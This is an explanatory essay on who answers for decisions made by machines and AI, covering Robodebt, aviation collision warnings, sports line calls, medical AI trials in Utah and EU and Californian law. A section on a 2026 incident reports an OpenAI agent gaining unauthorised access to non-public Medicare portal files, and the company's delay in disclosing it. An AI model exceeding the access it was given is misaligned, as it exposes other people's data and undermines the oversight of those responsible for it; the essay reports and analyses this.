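The NACC later reversed this decision and published a 445-page report in 2026. It had heard all 39 witnesses in private. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, criticises this because the law allows public hearings in exceptional circumstances. In Robodebt, people could find out who had done what, but it was harder to make them face consequences.

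### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI was slow to report the incident. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on government emails, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The government also caused some of the delay, because the agency's staff did not see the email until the next day and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI had sent it.

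On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and began with an apology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. When members asked why it had not contacted ministers directly, he answered that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter for technical people, and that this was "not good enough". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said that OpenAI would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident, and that an alarm would go off if a model in training used the internet in a way it should not. The week before, the company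 had reported another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours.

OpenAI had said in September that its models "took actions we did not intend", which is how one would expect a developer to describe a responsibility gap. But Kwon explained, apologised and accepted criticism on the company's behalf. He did not deny, as Air Canada had, that the company was responsible for what its software did.

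The lack of intention may matter more in criminal law. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles wanted a taskforce to examine how the law applies when someone gains unauthorised access "in an unintended way". In November the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage.

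The committee could question and criticise OpenAI, but it could only recommend consequences. It wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, and on 10 November the government announced plans to require incident reports and create a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until it passes, companies can decide whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

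It has also agreed to consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This would close part of the responsibility gap, because the company would be guilty of its own carelessness, and a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended or predicted what the model did. A company that had taken every reasonable step would still not be guilty.

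Punishment can make it harder to get explanations. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by reviewing old records of its agents, and a company that expects a fine for everything it finds has a reason not to look. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report tries to deal with this by recommending that regulators be barred from basing penalties on information companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company for what they found.

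### A better machine that nobody answers for

Air Canada, the Australian government and OpenAI were all easy to find, but future machines may not have an owner who can answer for them. Developers go bankrupt, and people run copies of models that nobody controls. A British parliamentary committee heard that some models can't reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also listed inadequate liability and routes to redress among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

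Suppose a region can use such a program to send out ambulances. Human dispatchers make mistakes that kill 50 people a year. The program's mistakes kill 20, but nobody would be answerable for those deaths.

The case for using it is that 30 more people would live each year. It would be hard to justify their deaths to their families by saying that other families need someone to hold accountable. Robodebt also suggests that accountable humans often face few consequences. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome. If two people need the only ambulance, somebody will suffer whatever the dispatcher decides, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare her the guilt. Victims can also be compensated without anyone being blamed, as in New Zealand, where a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless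 of fault since 1974.

The case against is that the figure of 20 deaths describes the past. If a hospital closes or the roads change, the program's mistakes might kill 60 people a year, and nobody would have a duty to notice or fix it. No one would be obliged to tell the families of the dead what had happened, either. New Zealand's scheme has less of this problem because a public agency runs it and answers to the government.

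A health authority could remove much of this objection by taking responsibility for the program. The authority would have to monitor the results, investigate deaths, compensate families and switch the program off if its results got worse. That would cost money, but probably not enough to outweigh saving 30 lives a year. If no authority were willing to do it, using the program might still be right as long as people could see that it was saving lives.

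A bail program that nobody answers for is much harder to defend. Most of the people it jailed needlessly would never show up in its record as mistakes. Even if the program makes fewer mistakes than judges, anyone it jails needs a person who has to give them reasons and can release them if those reasons are bad.

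## How have institutions divided decisions between people and machines?

Institutions usually divide a decision between people and machines. Their arrangements differ mainly in who acts first, who can override whom, how much time there is, and who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong.

### Collision warnings

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. If two airliners get dangerously close, their systems coordinate by radio to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. These instructions, called resolution advisories, usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other.

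In July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 69 people on the passenger jet and both pilots of the cargo plane died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

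The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he didn't know what instructions the two systems had given, because they had coordinated only with each other. Pilots who sometimes follow the machine and sometimes the controller can therefore be in more danger than pilots who always follow the same one, even if both give good advice.

In 2002, the rules did not settle whether pilots should obey the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, or the air traffic controller. The pilot James Albright (2012) writes in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that American regulations put TCAS first, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the question. He adds that two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had nearly collided in much the same way in January 2001. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved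 in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators called ICAO's rules ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' conclusion that, under the system's design, a crew's only procedure after an advisory is to follow it.

Since ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, pilots have had to follow an advisory from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

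His employer, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide, accepted the investigators' criticism of its training and safety management. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

### Line calls in tennis

Tennis let machines decide line calls in stages. From 2007 to 2024, players at Wimbledon could challenge a line judge's call and have a video review decide it (Dayton Daily News, *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed*). The tournament then announced that an electronic system would make the calls on every court from 2025 (Fortune, 2024), and it replaced the line judges after almost 150 years. Players can no longer challenge a call, because the system that once reviewed challenged calls now makes all of them.

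In July 2025, during a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, operators accidentally switched off Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system on part of one side of Centre Court for a full game. The club said the system missed three calls in that time, according to Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*. The umpire made two of them himself without knowing that the system was off. On the third, Kartal hit a ball clearly out, and no call came. The umpire stopped play, made a phone call and had the players replay the point.

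A correct call would have given Pavlyuchenkova a 5–4 lead in the set, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder*. Instead she lost the replayed point and then the game. She won the match anyway, and both players got an apology.

KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* reports that the club blamed human error and removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking by hand. This prevents the same mistake, but it also leaves operators with one fewer way to stop a system that goes wrong. The umpire can still halt a match. The tournament no longer had line judges, who would have been watching that line even with the cameras off.

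### Baseball's appeals to a machine

In 2026, Major League Baseball kept its human umpires but let players appeal to a machine. After the umpire calls a pitch a ball or a strike, the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call by immediately tapping his cap or helmet, and a camera system that tracked the pitch decides. According to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning.

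The league first had to define a strike exactly. The traditional rule refers to a batter's knees, shoulders and trousers, which move. The machine's zone, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, is 17 inches wide, the same as home plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the player's measured height. For a player who is 72 inches tall, that is from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. People defined the zone by choosing those percentages, so the machine can be wrong only about where the ball went.

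During the regular season, players made 10,557 challenges and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers, who see the pitch from directly behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players mostly challenge calls that looked wrong to them, so the 54% overstates how often umpires are wrong. In April, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that players were challenging about 2.6% of ball and strike calls. If that rate held all season, the machine changed about 1.4% of all ball and strike calls. Some wrong calls also stood because nobody challenged them.

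In the experiments on overriding, people often replaced a machine's correct decision with a wrong one. A baseball player can't do this, because the machine checks his objection before anything changes. A bad challenge only uses up one of his team's chances to correct a later mistake, so teams have a reason to be selective about who challenges. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) reports that the Dodgers outfielder Andy Pages lost 14 of his 25 challenges in the regular season. After he lost another in the playoffs, his manager barred him from making any more. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times and never challenged.

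### A licence to screen eyes

In medicine, some machines decide alone, but only in a small set of cases. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first such device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. If it finds more than mild damage, it refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise it recommends another test in a year. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it excludes people with certain other eye problems or earlier eye surgery.

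In a study of 900 patients, the program correctly identified 87.4% of those who had more than mild eye damage and 89.5% of those who didn't. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have such damage, it would find about 87 of them and miss 13, and it would send about 95 people without it to a specialist. The specialist can correct the false alarms, but the 13 might not get another test until the following year. The program can still do a lot of good if many patients would otherwise have had no eye test.

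The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the program's errors when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has recommended this for developers of autonomous systems since 2019. The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor who runs the test usually can't read the photographs well enough to check the answer. Medicare, the American public health insurer, proposed in July 2026 to pay for retinal programs like this in a new category of software services, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

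### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title. The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If everything fits the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

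The agreement reduces supervision in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are small for detecting rare harms. If the AI seriously harmed none of the first 250 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or one patient in about 400.

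The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the trial. State officials refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the trial was already safe because a licensed physician approved every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first phase, because the trial is meant to find out whether the AI can work without that approval.

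About seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of these. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Overall, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. For every 1,000 requests, about 22 recommended renewals had no physician's approval even after two reviews, and about 87 patients had to wait for a doctor unnecessarily.

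Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, although the state has started an independent review. The company's physicians judged each case mainly from what the AI had asked, so they could miss a problem it hadn't asked about. An update on the state's trial page, Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months, but that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

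If a renewal harms a patient, she can sue Doctronic, because the agreement leaves all her legal remedies in place. The company has to protect the state's regulators from any claims, and it has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. A renewal can also carry the name of a clinician who did nothing except lend it. The state has promised not to discipline clinicians for this, which keeps them from taking the blame for a machine they didn't control, but a patient who reads the name may think a person has checked the prescription.

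In October Utah announced three more trials. One, run by Nolla Health, goes further by letting an AI write first prescriptions, though only for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board beforehand, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. According to Holland & Knight, Nolla can reduce supervision only if its AI agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a patient who should not get the drug. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that another company, August AI, will test refills like Doctronic's under what state officials call "clearer liability provisions".

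### European law

Some laws instead make human decisions the default and allow exceptions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

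The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

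Under the ruling, the test is who has real influence over a decision, not who signs it. The ruling also puts duties on the company that knows how the score works. But it doesn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, the score clearly determines the outcome. If it refuses 60%, a court would have to examine how the loan officers used the other information they had. Someone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the company responsible.

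Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and many police uses, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

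Developers were supposed to comply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect that July, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, Article 22 remains the more important protection for someone whose loan application was rejected by a computer.

### Insurance and dismissals in California

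Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment. But only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. The law doesn't require a person to approve a request, which makes sense because insurers save money when they wrongly refuse treatment but lose money when they wrongly pay for it.

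Insurers generally have five business days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, which is enough time for a real review. But ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after a program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor who works that fast would break California's requirement to consider each patient's circumstances, but a patient who gets a signed refusal can't tell how long the doctor took.

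In September 2026 California also adopted a law against firing workers by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar aim in October 2025. Like the SCHUFA case, such a ban raises the question of how much a manager has to do before the decision is really hers. If a program ranks 200 warehouse workers by speed and a manager dismisses the bottom ten without asking why they were slow, the program has chosen who is fired, even though the manager signed the letters.

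### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight that rules like these require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by algorithms alone, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. All of them depend on officials noticing when the algorithm is wrong. The evidence on overrides suggests that officials often won't, and Green found little reason to think that training or explanations would fix this.

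Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. An agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it effectively. The public should be able to review the agency's case before it uses the system. Under his proposal, a court could not install a bail program just by promising that judges would check its recommendations. It would first have to test whether judges who check them make better decisions than judges who don't.

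This is a strong argument against relying on a supervisor to catch errors unaided, but there are other reasons to involve a person. When a person makes the decision, those affected can take their objections to that person and challenge the answer before a higher authority. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have a right to contest significant decisions made by AI, much as they can contest many decisions by officials.

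Objections also make the reviewer's task easier. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions about different people and gets 100 wrong. An official who checks every decision will find one error per hundred cases. If she checks only the decisions people object to, and half of those 100 people object along with 1% of the others, she has 149 cases, and about a third of the objections are justified. She can spend 67 times as long on each case in the same total time, and the person objecting can tell her something that isn't in the file.

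The weakness is that the other 50 people never appeal. They may not know that they can, or what to object to. A Court of Justice ruling in February 2025 helped with the second problem. An Austrian phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that companies must explain, in terms people can understand, how they used a person's data to reach such a result.

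The reply to Green is therefore a good argument for having a person hear appeals, but a weaker one for having a person sign every decision. Even appeals don't always need a person. In baseball, a machine can decide an appeal when the only question is where the ball went, but a machine can't decide an appeal from a borrower who says the bank is asking the wrong question about her. Some philosophers would add that she has a moral right to a human decision even if the appeal changes nothing.

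### Who usually gets the final word

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who can override | Time to override | Who pays for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Machine | Pilot, if the manoeuvre would be dangerous | Seconds | Those on board, with the airline or air traffic service possibly liable |
| Wimbledon line calls | Machine | Nobody, while it works | None | The player |
| Baseball pitches | Umpire | Machine, if a player challenges | The challenge must be immediate | The team |
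| Eye screening | Machine | Specialist, if the result is positive | Days or weeks | The patient, with the maker liable |
| Utah renewals, first phase | Machine | Physician | Until the physician approves it | The patient, who can sue the company |
| Automated credit decisions in the EU | Machine | A person at the company, in many cases | Days or weeks | The applicant, who can claim compensation for a breach |
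| Insurance refusals in California | AI can review, but only a clinician can refuse | Independent reviewers, if the patient appeals | Days or weeks | The patient, unless the appeal succeeds |

Institutions tend to let machines make the final decision when time is short, people agree on the aim, and someone can check afterwards whether the machine was right. The law tends to require a person to make decisions that refuse someone money, work or treatment, and it more readily allows machines to approve requests than refuse them. California's insurers can let AI approve treatment but not refuse it, and Doctronic's system is meant eventually to renew prescriptions alone and pass doubtful requests to a doctor.

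Eye screening is an exception to this last tendency. The program's most dangerous mistake is telling a sick patient that he is fine, and no specialist checks that answer. Utah is an exception to the rule about time, since a prescription renewal can usually wait a few hours. The state's reasons for automating renewals are cost and a shortage of doctors, especially in rural areas.

Clear standards don't fully explain how sports divide decisions either. Baseball has tried having a machine call every pitch in minor-league games, but it still lets umpires call pitches first. The French Open has kept its line judges, although the other three major tennis tournaments have replaced theirs with machines. The standards are equally clear in all of these cases, so the organisers must also care about what kind of game they want.
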